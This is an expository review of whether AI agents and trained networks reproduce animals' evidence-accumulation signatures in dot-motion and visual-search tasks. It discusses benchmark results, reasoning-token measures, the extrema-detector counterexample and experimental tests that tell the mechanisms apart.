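CogArena's dot task has 100 trials, 20 at each of five coherences. On each trial, 200 dots move for two seconds, and the signal dots shift three pixels per frame. The researchers switched off the response deadline so that slow answers wouldn't count as missed trials. The table shows how many sessions showed each signature, out of those with enough data to test for it.

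| Signature | Weight | Gemini 3 Flash | Other three models | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with coherence | 2.0 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct answers get faster as coherence rises | 1.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Accuracy above chance at the lowest coherence above zero | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Accuracy above chance overall | 1.0 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

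None of the 21 testable sessions showed significantly faster responses at higher coherence. This result is uninformative about the model's decision process because the scaffold sent one screenshot per step, and a step lasts far longer than a frame. A single frame contains no motion, so dots at 51.2% coherence look like dots at 3.2%. An agent that received only that frame had no evidence to accumulate, and its response times can't show how it would have used any. The same result would count against evidence accumulation if the agents had watched the dots as a monkey does.

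If the screenshots conveyed no motion, all the agents should have been guessing, but Gemini 3 Flash beat chance in nine of its ten sessions.

The researchers also ran a stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol, once on each task, and its dot-motion result adds to the puzzle. It scored 71.8 out of 100 overall, with full marks for completion and 0.5 for signatures. The weights are 0.15 for completion, 0.35 for accuracy and 0.50 for signatures, so its accuracy score must have been (0.718 − 0.15 − 0.25)/0.35, or 0.91. That score is the average of overall accuracy and accuracy at low, medium and high coherence. None of these four measures can exceed 1, so the lowest was at least 0.64. The model was therefore more accurate than the average person in the reference data at every level of difficulty.

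These models could not have reached that accuracy from a single frame, so they must have had other information, perhaps a second screenshot of the same trial or a clue elsewhere on the page. The published analysis doesn't establish which. A researcher could test this by scrambling the order of the frames while leaving the rest of the page unchanged. An agent that still answered correctly would be using something other than motion.

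Removing the screenshots altogether cut the overall dot-motion score by 53%, but it also cut the score for phishing emails by 49%, even though their full text was still available. The agents seem to use screenshots partly to find their way around a page, so removing them doesn't identify the source.

The signature score of 0.5 for gpt-5.6-sol also shows a weakness in the scoring. The score is consistent with an agent that performed above chance both overall and at low coherence, but showed no significant rise in accuracy with coherence and did not respond faster. An agent that is nearly always right has little room to improve as the motion gets stronger, so it loses marks on the most heavily weighted signature because it is good at the task.

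gpt-5.6-sol had a mean signature score of 0.656 over all ten tasks. Its largest gain over the inexpensive models was in picture recognition, where it scored 1.0 and they averaged 0.235. However, it scored higher than the best inexpensive model on only four tasks, and one session per task is too few for a firm ranking. CogArena's published results include no newer model.

### Ways around the screenshot problem

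A scaffold could capture video or several screenshots a second, which CogArena's platform allows, but the model would still need to extract motion from the frames. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested video models on patterns that are visible only across frames. People identified 98% of them, and every model scored 0%. Those models are more than a year old, so a researcher should repeat the test on any current model before giving it the dot task. The dot task won't produce a useful psychometric curve if the model can't detect motion at 100% coherence.

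Another solution is to use a stimulus that fits in one picture. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) showed models striped patterns at different contrasts, asked whether they could detect a pattern, and fitted psychometric curves to the proportion of "yes" answers. Each condition had only ten presentations, so a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Still pictures can measure a model's sensitivity, but they can't test whether it accumulates evidence over time, because looking longer brings no new evidence.

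### Response times that measure the server

On the dot task, the agents' median response time was about twelve times that of people. Most of this time went to sending a screenshot, running the model and carrying out its action. *CogArena* therefore scores only relative speed within a session, since an agent that is slow overall can still respond faster on easy trials than on hard ones.

This works only if the delay is steady, and the agents' delays varied a lot. The agents took about twelve seconds to respond, assuming people take about one. In every task, the standard deviation of an agent's response times in a typical session was at least 27% of their mean, which is more than three seconds for a mean of twelve. The monkeys slowed down by 0.41 seconds from the easiest to the hardest trials. With so much variation, the same slowing in an agent would be very unlikely to show up in 100 trials,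 even if the agent saw the motion perfectly. Across CogArena's tasks, agents passed only 30 of 217 tests of relative speed, and this variation could explain some of the failures.

Some have claimed that AI agents already imitate human reaction times in online studies. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that several of their 39 online participants had response times resembling bot data. The bot data came from a simulation that drew times from a normal distribution, not from a working agent. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that unusual response times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original researchers accepted that their markers could not show that bots had taken part, but maintained that online studies are vulnerable.

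### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers have used the number of tokens in this reasoning in place of reaction time because it doesn't depend on server speed.

In the best-known study, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of a model's reasoning with human response times on seven kinds of reasoning problem. Models usually wrote more on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations as 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across the seven task averages.

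A correlation between how much a model writes and how long people take to respond can come partly from the length of the question. People need longer to read a long question, and a model may write more because it has more to restate. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time, so the researchers removed the effect of length from both measures before comparing them. Dot tasks avoid this problem because every display is equally complex, but in visual search a harder display often contains more items to describe.

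Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on a setting that controls how much effort a model uses. The correlations with human times barely changed between low, medium and high effort, but this was a weak test because the setting also barely changed the number of tokens, especially in arithmetic. Their comparison of easier and harder arithmetic problems is more informative. Problems with more numbers, more digits or a carry led to longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons, and people also take longer to answer them. Token counts follow difficulty to some extent, even if a model also writes at length about trivial sums.

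Comparing errors with correct answers reveals a difference between people and models that the correlations don't capture. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from visual puzzles on which people and models roughly agreed about which items took longer. When people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. Models reasoned for longer in failed attempts than in successful ones. People seem to give up on some puzzles, while models keep writing. The same comparison also separated rats from humans on the dots task.

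### Visual search with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, applied the token measure to visual search, where a still picture contains the whole stimulus. On some displays the target was a red T among black Ts, which people find at once regardless of the number of letters. On others it was a red T among red Ls and black Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it. People take longer on this task, called conjunction search, as the number of letters grows. Each display had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half had no target. The model received one picture and one question per trial. The human data came from a public set of 75,910 trials with similar tasks.

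GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens regardless of the number of black Ts, but more as conjunction displays grew. Across 16 conditions, its average token count correlated at 0.73 with people's average reaction time. Wick had neither asked it to work harder on larger displays nor trained it on human reaction times.

The slopes allow a more detailed comparison. People take longer to confirm that a target is absent than to find one that is present, presumably because they have to check more of the display.

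| Search | Extra effort per item, target present | Extra effort per item, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, T among Ls in one colour | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8, conjunction | 0.90 tokens | 0.07 tokens |

In conjunction search, both models reversed the human order. The correlation of 0.73 is a weak check for such a reversal, since it mostly reflects features that the two sets of data share, such as more effort on larger conjunction displays. If effort followed the slopes in the table exactly, all conditions started from the same level and searching among black Ts added nothing, the correlation between people and GPT-5.5 would be 0.68 even with the order reversed. Swapping GPT-5.5's two slopes to restore the human order would raise it to 0.98.

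Wick suggests that the models may spend tokens locating and justifying a target they have found, and stop early when they are about to answer "no". The reversal isn't general, though, because GPT-5.5 showed the human order when all the letters had the same colour and the target was a T among Ls. Whether it appears to search like people therefore depends on the display.

A model might also use more tokens on a crowded picture only because the letters are harder to make out. Wick tested this by blurring large displays while keeping their colours and layout. GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on the sharp originals as on mildly blurred versions. Poor resolution is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have written more about crowded pictures because there was more to describe.

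Claude Opus 4.8 controls how much it reasons before answering. On the T-among-Ls displays, it used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters, and it was right every time. This nearly constant token count can't show that the search was easy, because it excludes any processing that happened without written reasoning.

Some difficulties show up in a model's accuracy but not in its token count. In another experiment, the models had to say whether a tilted bar was present among vertical ones. The displays without a tilted bar were hard for both models. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in only 51 of 100 such trials, while GPT-5.5 made no errors but used far more tokens than in the opposite task, which was to look for a vertical bar among tilted ones. People find the tilted bar easier to detect, because it stands out among vertical ones. The wording may have contributed to the models' pattern,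 since the question asked about a "tilted" bar in one task and a "vertical" bar in the other.

Another possible measure, which needs no written reasoning, is the spread of a model's answer probabilities. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices. A statistical model based on the entropy of Centaur's answers explained 87% of the variance in people's response times, compared with 75% when it used the language model without that further training. Both figures include differences that the statistical model fitted separately, such as those between participants, so entropy alone explains less. Centaur's training on human choices makes it a poor test of whether human-like timing can arise without human data.

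### Rodent tasks as text

*CheeseBench* turned nine rodent experiments, including mazes and lever pressing, into small maps made of text characters. Each model received the map and its rewards, but no description of the goal. Of the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average success rate of 86.7%. The best model with downloadable weights reached 68.0%, and a random agent reached 38.0%. The estimated rodent average was 78.9%.

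It is unsafe to conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed rodents, because *CheeseBench* showed each task in three views and counted only the model's best view. The leading models had only ten trials per view, so chance raised some of the best scores. Under this rule, a model with a true success rate of 80% in every view would score about 90% on average. Counting only the standard top-down view lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could put the leading model below the rodent estimate.

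The rodent figures are also rough estimates, and they describe animals after several training sessions, while the models started without practice. The figures depend on the choice of animals too. For the shuttle box, where a rat learns to move to another compartment before a shock arrives, *CheeseBench* uses a 70% avoidance rate from rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Sedentary rats in the same source avoided about 53% of shocks.

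Converting a task to text can also change what it measures. In the water maze, a rodent has to remember where a hidden platform is, but the text map shows the platform as a symbol. A simple path-finding program that reads the map succeeds every time without learning anything about the maze.

The differences between tasks are more informative than the average. In the radial arm maze, where an animal has to remember which arms it has visited, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on every trial and the best downloadable model succeeded on 10%. On the shuttle box, most leading commercial models scored only 10 to 40%, while a smaller downloadable model scored 95%. A simple reinforcement-learning program that stores values in a table scored 100% on the shuttle box but failed every spatial maze.

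## Why matching curves do not establish a shared mechanism

The language models mostly failed to produce an animal's curves on the dot task, but the recurrent agents of Wispinski and colleagues did produce them. After a success like that, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Animals accumulate evidence.
2. Accumulating evidence makes accuracy rise and reaction time fall as coherence increases.
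3. The agent's accuracy rises and its reaction time falls in the same way.
4. Therefore, the agent accumulates evidence.

The first three statements can all be true and the fourth false. The conclusion would follow only if nothing but accumulation produced such curves, and one counterexample is enough to refute that. Wispinski and colleagues accept that speed and accuracy alone can't support a claim of primate-like decision making, so they also examined activity inside their networks.

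### An agent that adds nothing up

Suppose an agent uses the simplest form of extrema detection. On each step it receives one number from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. The mean is the strength of the stimulus, positive for rightward motion. The agent answers "right" at the first number above 2 and "left" at the first number below −2, and it forgets all the others.

When m is 0.5, a number has a 6.68% chance of exceeding 2 and a 0.62% chance of falling below −2. The agent therefore answers on 7.30% of steps and waits an average of 1/0.0730, or 13.7, steps. It is correct in 6.68/7.30, or 91.5%, of its answers. The table gives the same calculation for four strengths, alongside the best-fitting accumulation model.

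| Strength m | Detector's accuracy | Accumulator's accuracy | Detector's mean steps | Accumulator's mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The accumulator fits this closely because its sensitivity, threshold and non-decision time are all free parameters. Its non-decision time has to be 4.9 steps shorter than the detector's. If the detector really spent 20 steps on sensing and moving, the fit would estimate 15.1 steps, and a researcher could not detect the error from the two curves.

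The accuracies agree because both models' odds of being right grow with stimulus strength in almost the same way. A number x is exp(2mx) times as likely under rightward motion of strength m as under leftward motion. The accumulator always stops at the same total, so its odds grow exponentially. The detector always stops at a number just beyond 2, about 2.4 on average, so its odds grow almost exponentially. In both models, errors take as long as correct answers at any given strength, so comparing their response times doesn't distinguish the models either.

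An independent estimate of non-decision time would distinguish the detector from the accumulator. With that time fixed at its true value, the accumulator that best fits the detector's mean response times predicts accuracies of 82, 96 and 99.8% at the three strengths above zero, while the detector's actual accuracies are 77, 91 and 99%.

The detector's results are also close to those of real animals. The next table compares them with results from Roitman and Shadlen's two monkeys. The comparison assumes that m is proportional to coherence and uses three hand-picked values: m equals 1 at 25.6% coherence, a step lasts 19 milliseconds, and non-decision time is 405 milliseconds.

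| Coherence | Monkeys' accuracy | Detector's accuracy | Monkeys' reaction time | Detector's reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no right answer | 50% | 826 ms | 823 ms |
| 3.2% | 64% | 64% | 806 ms | 808 ms |
| 6.4% | 78% | 77% | 758 ms | 768 ms |
| 12.8% | 94% | 91% | 675 ms | 665 ms |
| 25.6% | 99.5% | 99% | 542 ms | 524 ms |
| 51.2% | 100% | 100% | 423 ms | 443 ms |

The accumulation model matched these times about as closely, but the two models differ in quantities that the curves don't show. The detector needs about 65 milliseconds more non-decision time than the accumulation model and roughly twice the sensitivity to motion.

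Palmer and colleagues' ratio of halfway coherences would not reliably distinguish this detector from people. Fitting the detector's curves the same way they fitted human curves gives a ratio of about 3.2, within one standard error of their human average.

### Three task designs and the same ambiguity

In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) showed that this problem also arises outside reaction-time tasks. They simulated extrema detection and an even simpler strategy called snapshot, in which the subject uses only one sample of the display, taken at a random moment.

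In some tasks, the experimenter varies how long the stimulus lasts. Accuracy usually improves with viewing time, and researchers have taken this as a sign that subjects average out noise. But a detector that does no averaging also improves if it guesses whenever the display ends before a strong sample arrives, because it has to guess on fewer trials when displays are longer. With m at 0.5, the detector above would be right on 63% of trials after 5 steps, 72% after 10, 82% after 20 and 89% after 40.

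In other tasks, every display lasts equally long, and researchers measure how the timing of a brief change in the motion alters its effect on the choice. A subject that weighs the whole display equally should be influenced as much by late changes as by early ones. In simulations with 30,000 trials, both non-integrating strategies also produced this flat profile. Each simulated choice depended on at most one moment, but that moment varied from trial to trial, so the average covered the whole display.

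For the reaction-time task, Stine and colleagues fitted the accumulation model to the mean reaction times of a simulated detector of extremes, then used the fit to predict the detector's accuracy. The prediction was almost perfect. Kang and colleagues had run the same kind of test on five people's reports of when they had decided. Stine and colleagues conclude that the success of that test wasn't definitive behavioural evidence of accumulation. They also conclude that Kang and colleagues' main finding, that people's reports reflect when a threshold was reached, would still hold if the people had been detecting extremes. They add that their own group had relied on such fits in earlier work.

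The full distributions of reaction times contain some information about which strategy produced them, but extracting it takes many trials. Stine and colleagues simulated 600 datasets, half from each strategy, and fitted both models to each one. They looked for a difference between the models of at least 10 on a standard measure of fit. Because the models have equal numbers of parameters, a difference of 10 means the data are about 150 times as probable under the better model.

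| Trials in the dataset | Datasets without strong support for either model |
|---|---|
| 120 | 181 of 200 |
| 1,200 | 63 of 200 |
| 12,000 | 1 of 200 |

CogArena's dot task has 100 trials per session, which is usually too few to tell which of two models better fits an agent's decisions, even if the agent sees the motion perfectly. Researchers can easily run a trained network for 12,000 trials, but the comparison would still only show which of the two models fits better, and the network could be using a third strategy.

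### What people and animals turned out to do

Stine and colleagues then tested six people, including one of the researchers. Each did about 1,800 dot-motion trials in which they chose when to answer and 3,000 in which the computer set the viewing time. The researchers assumed a person's sensitivity to motion was the same in both kinds of trial. To estimate non-decision time, they asked each person to respond as fast as possible to 300 to 400 displays at 100% coherence, where deciding should take almost no time. The average response times ranged from 326 to 420 milliseconds.

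With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every person. Accumulation clearly succeeded for three people. Two others were best described by a leaky accumulator, whose total decays toward zero unless new evidence arrives. For them, evidence lost half its influence in a little under 0.6 seconds. None of the models described the sixth person well.

The individual results depended heavily on the choice of test. For those two leaky accumulators, extrema detection predicted accuracy from mean reaction times better than perfect accumulation did, but perfect accumulation won decisively when the researchers compared the full distributions of reaction times.

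Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) looked at more species in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*. They reanalysed experiments in which each stimulus was a series of separate samples, so they knew exactly how much evidence the subject had received and when.

| Subjects | Judgment | Samples in each trial | Trials per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 monkeys | Direction of motion | 7 pulses of about 150 ms | 72,137 and 33,416 |
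| 9 people | Overall tilt of a series of gratings | 5 to 10 gratings | 480 |
| 5 rats | Which of two speakers was louder | 10 or 20 sounds of 50 ms | 42,474 to 77,810 |

A model that summed the samples described the choices of all 16 subjects better than the extrema detection or snapshot models did. Some of the people were also too accurate to have relied on a single sample. Six of the nine were more accurate than the best possible extrema detector, and eight were more accurate than the best possible snapshot strategy.

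More direct evidence came from trials on which the strongest single sample and the total pointed in opposite directions. These made up 2.6% of one monkey's trials and 5.5% of the other's. A detector should tend to follow the strongest sample, but both monkeys, the people and the rats all followed the total more often.

Hyafil and colleagues also compared the influence of early and late samples. Suppose the early samples strongly favour right and the late ones favour neither side. A subject that sums them will nearly always choose right. A subject that attends to only the early part on half the trials and only the late part on the other half will choose right on 75% of trials, because it guesses whenever it attends to the late part. The subjects' choices looked much more like summing, although the pattern was less clear in one of the monkeys.

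One test was inconclusive. The researchers expected extrema detection to give strong samples a disproportionate influence, but the detector that best fitted the monkeys' data had so much internal noise that weak samples often triggered it too, so its weighting looked like an accumulator's. The summing model also had an advantage in some comparisons because it could give each position in the series its own weight. The snapshot model had similar freedom but still did worse.

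None of these subjects could choose when to answer, so the study doesn't directly cover the reaction-time task. Hyafil and colleagues point to other experiments that found accumulation in that kind of task, in people counting and in rats judging textures with their whiskers. They also argue that a subject free to stop would have little reason to wait through a long display and then use only one sample.

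Together, the two studies give fairly strong support to the argument's first premise, that animals accumulate evidence. The argument still fails, because an agent could match the animal's curves by detecting extremes instead. An agent may even be better than an animal at detecting extremes. According to earlier work that Stine and colleagues cite, neurons in the visual cortex would need implausibly clear signals for extrema detection to explain performance on the dot task. A network has no noisy neurons, so only the noise in the display and the quality of its motion filters limit the clarity of its signal. The memoryless agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained did well on the task.

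### How far a match should change belief

A match between curves is still some evidence for a shared mechanism. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely accumulators are to produce the match than rival strategies are. Multiplying this ratio by the odds in favor of an accumulator before the comparison gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose that 90% of agents that accumulate evidence would match the animals' curves, and that 80% of agents that do something else would also match. These figures are illustrative, but the second is high because an agent that learns the task by any mechanism will usually be faster and more accurate on easy trials. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A researcher who was 50% confident that the agent accumulates evidence should be 53% confident after seeing a match.

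With these figures, a mismatch is more informative than a match. Accumulators fail to match 10% of the time and rivals 20%, so a mismatch would lower the same researcher's confidence from 50% to 33%.

Matching more signatures adds less evidence than their number suggests, because the signatures are not independent. An agent that has learned the task will tend to be more accurate, faster and more confident on easy trials. Even if the signatures were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, it would take 25 matches to raise the probability that the agent is an accumulator from 50% to 95%. A single test that 90% of accumulators and only 5% of rivals would pass raises it by about the same amount.

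The probability that a network uses accumulation also depends on how likely that was before its curves were found to match. Decades of recordings and stimulation experiments support accumulation in monkeys, but none of that evidence applies to a new network. If the researcher had given accumulation a 10% chance, the match would raise it to 11%.

Researchers often mistakenly present any sensible-looking pattern as support for accumulation. *A cross-species framework for investigating perceptual evidence accumulation* treated the rise of accuracy with response time as a sign of accumulation in mice, rats and people. A reviewer pointed out that the basic drift diffusion model predicts no such rise. Neither does the simple extrema detector, so the rise can't favour one basic model over the other.

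### From a model to a brain

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that research comparing networks with brains often invites a formal fallacy, affirming the consequent. Researchers may reasonably hold that if a model works as people do, its output will correlate with human data. They commit the fallacy if they observe the correlation and conclude that the model works as people do.

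Their example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, but one has clockwork inside and the other has a chip. Someone can learn the time from either clock, but can't learn how one works by opening the other. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as the extrema detector and the accumulator can on the dot task.

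Guest and Martin also point out that researchers treat success and failure inconsistently. Researchers often count a match with human data as evidence that a network is human-like. But when a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes the network label it a gibbon, they usually propose changing the network's training or design rather than conclude that it is unlike a human. A comparison can't test for a shared mechanism if a mismatch never counts against one.

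A defender could reply that scientists rarely intend such claims as deductions. They look for the best available explanation of the evidence, which can be reasonable without being logically valid. Guest and Martin accept inference to the best explanation, while noting that it has the same logical form as the fallacy, but they object that it needs good explanations to choose from. This fits the likelihood-ratio argument, since nobody can estimate how often rival explanations would match without first specifying some. Guest and Martin recommend that researchers write out the direction of their inference and separate what a system does from how it does it.

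In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism of the benchmarks that rank image-recognition networks by their similarity to people and monkeys. These benchmarks average over pictures that differ in many ways at once, so a high score doesn't show which features the network used. They prefer to change one feature at a time and check whether the network and the person respond alike.

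In one study, researchers added pixels to photographs so that the pixels' position indicated the category, and networks learned to use the pixels and ignore the objects. The researchers then compared such a network with neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They measured how differently the network responded to each pair of pictures, did the same for the neurons, and correlated the two sets of differences. For some placements of the pixels, the network that relied on them matched the neurons as well as networks with ordinary training did. Similar internal activity, like similar behaviour, can therefore occur without a shared mechanism.

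That criticism covers more than the dot task. A dot-task comparison already meets part of the demand, because the experimenter varies one feature, coherence, and holds the others fixed. But varying coherence does little to distinguish the two strategies, because both predict nearly the same response to it.

Bowers and colleagues want models to face what philosophers of statistics call severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one such test, in which a network seems to classify figures as people do until the experimenter rearranges their parts, for example by moving the upper part below the lower one. People then change their answer, but the network doesn't. The same article discusses the suggestion that peer review discourages such tests by rewarding experiments that highlight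 similarities.

The stimulus can also create a resemblance. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* finds that people and networks responded alike to changes in stimulus energy, and suggests that the stimulus may have produced the shared pattern without any special mechanism in the network. In the dot task, the display is less informative at low coherence for every subject, so some of the similarity between their curves comes from the display.

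### Do shared constraints make convergence likely?

Defenders of network models reply that if a task is hard enough, few solutions will work, so a brain and a network that both solve it will probably have found similar ones. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops the idea for the simplest solutions to hard tasks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that patterns of similarity across brain regions show the limits of models derived from what a system ought to do.

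The principle is somewhat persuasive for the dot task, because a detector discards so much evidence. Suppose a detector has the monkeys' sensitivity under the accumulation model (k = 13.7) and must match that model's accuracy of 77.3% at 6.4% coherence. The accumulator needs 0.44 seconds on average. The detector's waiting time depends on how long each sample lasts, since a longer sample contains less noise relative to its signal.

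| Motion covered by one sample | Detector's mean decision time |
|---|---|
| 19 ms | more than 4 hours |
| 50 ms | 9.3 s |
| 100 ms | 1.3 s |

With brief samples, any pressure to save time would strongly favour accumulating them. The detector that resembled the monkeys avoided the four-hour wait only because it had twice the sensitivity. With 100-millisecond samples, the advantage of accumulation shrinks to a factor of three, and an agent might learn detection instead if that was easier. A detector using these samples also accumulates a little, because each sample combines all the motion within it. Stine and colleagues treat the two strategies as ends of a continuum, with leaky accumulators in between.

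The likelihood of convergence therefore depends on details such as the noise, the length of a sample and the penalty for waiting. Wispinski and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They acknowledge that accumulation may seem unsurprising, since it is thought to be the optimal solution to tasks like theirs. But it emerged reliably only with both memory and noisy training displays, so the basic dot task isn't hard enough to require a single solution.

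Even where the convergence argument works, matching curves add little to it. The argument gives a reason to expect accumulation before anyone has looked at the agent's behaviour, so it should be counted in the prior probability. If a task's constraints made accumulation 90% likely, a match between the curves with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 would raise that probability to 91%.

### Is likeness at an abstract level enough?

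Another reply is that nobody expects a network to have a monkey's neurons, and that a model can be correct about the steps that matter even though it leaves out most of what it represents. Wispinski and colleagues take this position. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), replying to Bowers and colleagues, defend deep networks as a general framework for psychology that researchers can extend when a model misses a particular phenomenon.

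Both points are good reasons to build such models. But a framework flexible enough to fit almost any result gains little support from matching one more.

Some researchers also doubt that the abstract level can be studied separately. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* notes that Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels of description with David Marr, later questioned whether they can be kept apart. Its examples include work on colour illusions and on how networks judge the distance between images. In both, the architecture affects which explanation holds. Memory is a similar case in the dot task, because it is built into a network and limits which strategies the network can learn.

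The reply about abstraction would answer someone who rejected a network merely because it lacks spikes or synapses. It doesn't help with the extrema detector, which uses a different algorithm from an accumulator. An accumulator keeps a running total while an extrema detector keeps nothing, and ignoring biological detail doesn't remove that difference.

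## Tests that separate one mechanism from another

An accumulator and an extrema detector can produce nearly the same curves, but only the accumulator uses weak samples. Researchers can therefore tell them apart by measuring or controlling the evidence moment by moment, and they can run the same tests on animals and agents.

### How much each moment of the display counts

At 0% coherence, some frames still contain slightly more rightward motion than others by chance. A researcher who has saved the frames can average the motion at each moment across trials that ended in a rightward choice, then subtract the same average for leftward choices. The difference is a weighting profile, or psychophysical kernel, which shows how strongly each moment influenced the choice.

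When every display lasts equally long, a perfect accumulator weighs all moments equally. Early moments count more if it stops at a threshold, because some frames arrive after it has decided, and late moments count more if it leaks. The detector from the previous section, which responds at the first number beyond ±2, also has a weighting profile that falls over time. With no net motion, it responds on 4.55% of steps, so it has decided on 37% of trials before the eleventh step, and that step has only 63% of the first step's influence. A higher cut-off makes the fall too gentle to notice, which is how Stine and colleagues got a flat profile from a detector.

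A flat or falling profile is therefore ambiguous, but a detector with a fixed cut-off can't produce a rising one. Hyafil and colleagues found that people gave more weight to later samples on average, and that two monkeys had profiles that neither rose nor fell steadily. The detector's failure to match these profiles is more informative than the accumulation model's success, because the accumulation model could weight each position separately.

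In reaction-time tasks, researchers align trials to the moment of response, which makes recent frames look important even for a perfect accumulator, because a burst of favourable evidence often carries the total over the threshold. Researchers can account for this by running simulated accumulators and detectors through the same analysis. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* did this for mice that licked when they detected a change in the speed of a visual stimulus. In the mice, the influence of past speed decayed with a time constant of 0.27 seconds, significantly longer than for a simulated agent that responded only to outliers.

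If a network has no internal randomness, the researcher can test it more directly by replaying a trial with one early frame slightly altered and seeing whether the response changes. Removing a little rightward motion from that frame will often delay a rightward answer in an accumulator, but it changes nothing in a detector unless that frame triggered the answer.

### Brief pulses of motion

Natural fluctuations are small, so experimenters sometimes add a brief pulse of extra motion. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, 100-millisecond pulses of weak motion affected both the choices and the reaction times of two monkeys doing the reaction-time task. A detector could also produce this effect, because the extra motion makes a strong sample more likely during the pulse. The two models make different predictions about what happens after the pulse ends.

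If a display at 0% coherence begins with a 100-millisecond rightward pulse of 4% coherence, an accumulator with the monkeys' approximate parameters (A = 0.7, k = 13.7) will choose right on 54% of trials instead of 50%, because the pulse shifts the accumulated evidence rightward by about 0.055 on average. Among decisions that end 0.2 seconds after the pulse, about 56% are rightward. A detector would choose right on 50% of those trials, because it retains no evidence from the pulse.

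The test is weaker for decisions that end long after the pulse. The accumulator has no leak, yet it chooses right on less than 51% of decisions that end 0.5 seconds after the pulse. A path that has gone that long without reaching either threshold depends little on where it started. A pulse effect that fades with reaction time therefore does not show that the subject forgets.

Presenting two pulses is a stronger test. If one pulse triggers a response 20% of the time and each pulse acts independently, two pulses will trigger a response 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). If the subject adds the pulses together, two pulses that are each too weak alone can trigger a response together. With normally distributed noise on each pulse, the response rate then rises to about 60%. The mice were more likely to lick after two fast pulses within 0.25 seconds of each other than independent effects would predict,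 while independent effects fully explained the outlier-detecting agent's behaviour.

Greater accuracy with two pulses than with one is weaker evidence that a subject sums them. *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference* describes a task in which monkeys saw two 80-millisecond pulses, separated by an eye movement, and reported the direction the pulses shared. A subject that is 70% correct with one pulse should reach 77% if it sums two equally noisy pulses. But it would reach 82% without summing if it either detected each pulse perfectly or missed it, and guessed only when it missed both.

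Opposing pulses of equal strength distinguish these two subjects. The summing subject has no net evidence, so it chooses each direction half the time. The detecting subject answers as soon as it notices a pulse, so it chooses the direction of the first one on 58% of trials.

### Viewing time set by the experimenter

Accuracy improves with viewing time under either strategy, so the test is whether a model can predict the amount of improvement. The researcher fits each model to reaction-time trials, in which the subject chose when to answer, then holds the fitted sensitivity fixed and predicts accuracy on trials in which the computer removed the dots.

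The next table does this for the accumulator and for the detector that resembled Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys. It ignores the accumulator's thresholds, which make little difference here, and counts viewing time from the first useful motion.

| Viewing time at 25.6% coherence | Accumulator's accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 78% | 68% |
| 100 ms | 87% | 80% |
| 200 ms | 94% | 91% |
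| 400 ms | 99% | 98% |

The shortest displays are the most useful, because a detector often has to guess after only two or three samples. A few hundred trials at 50 milliseconds could reveal the 10-point difference, provided the researcher already has a good estimate of sensitivity.

In the experiment by Stine and colleagues, the detector needed four to seven times the accumulator's sensitivity to fit the same person's reaction times. For one person, the estimated sensitivity was 103.3 for the detector and 15.7 for the accumulator. The detector then gave a visibly poor fit to accuracy in the computer-timed trials for four of the six people. It fitted reasonably well for the other two, so the researchers also needed the reaction-time results to reject it for them.

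An agent trained only to answer while dots are visible may do nothing when they disappear. That failure would be little evidence of its strategy. The researcher can also train the agent on trials where it must answer after the dots disappear, or count as its answer whichever of "left" and "right" it gives the higher probability when the display ends.

### Changing the task after training

A trained agent may have learned a rule that works only under its training conditions. A researcher can test for this by freezing the network's weights and changing one feature of the task.

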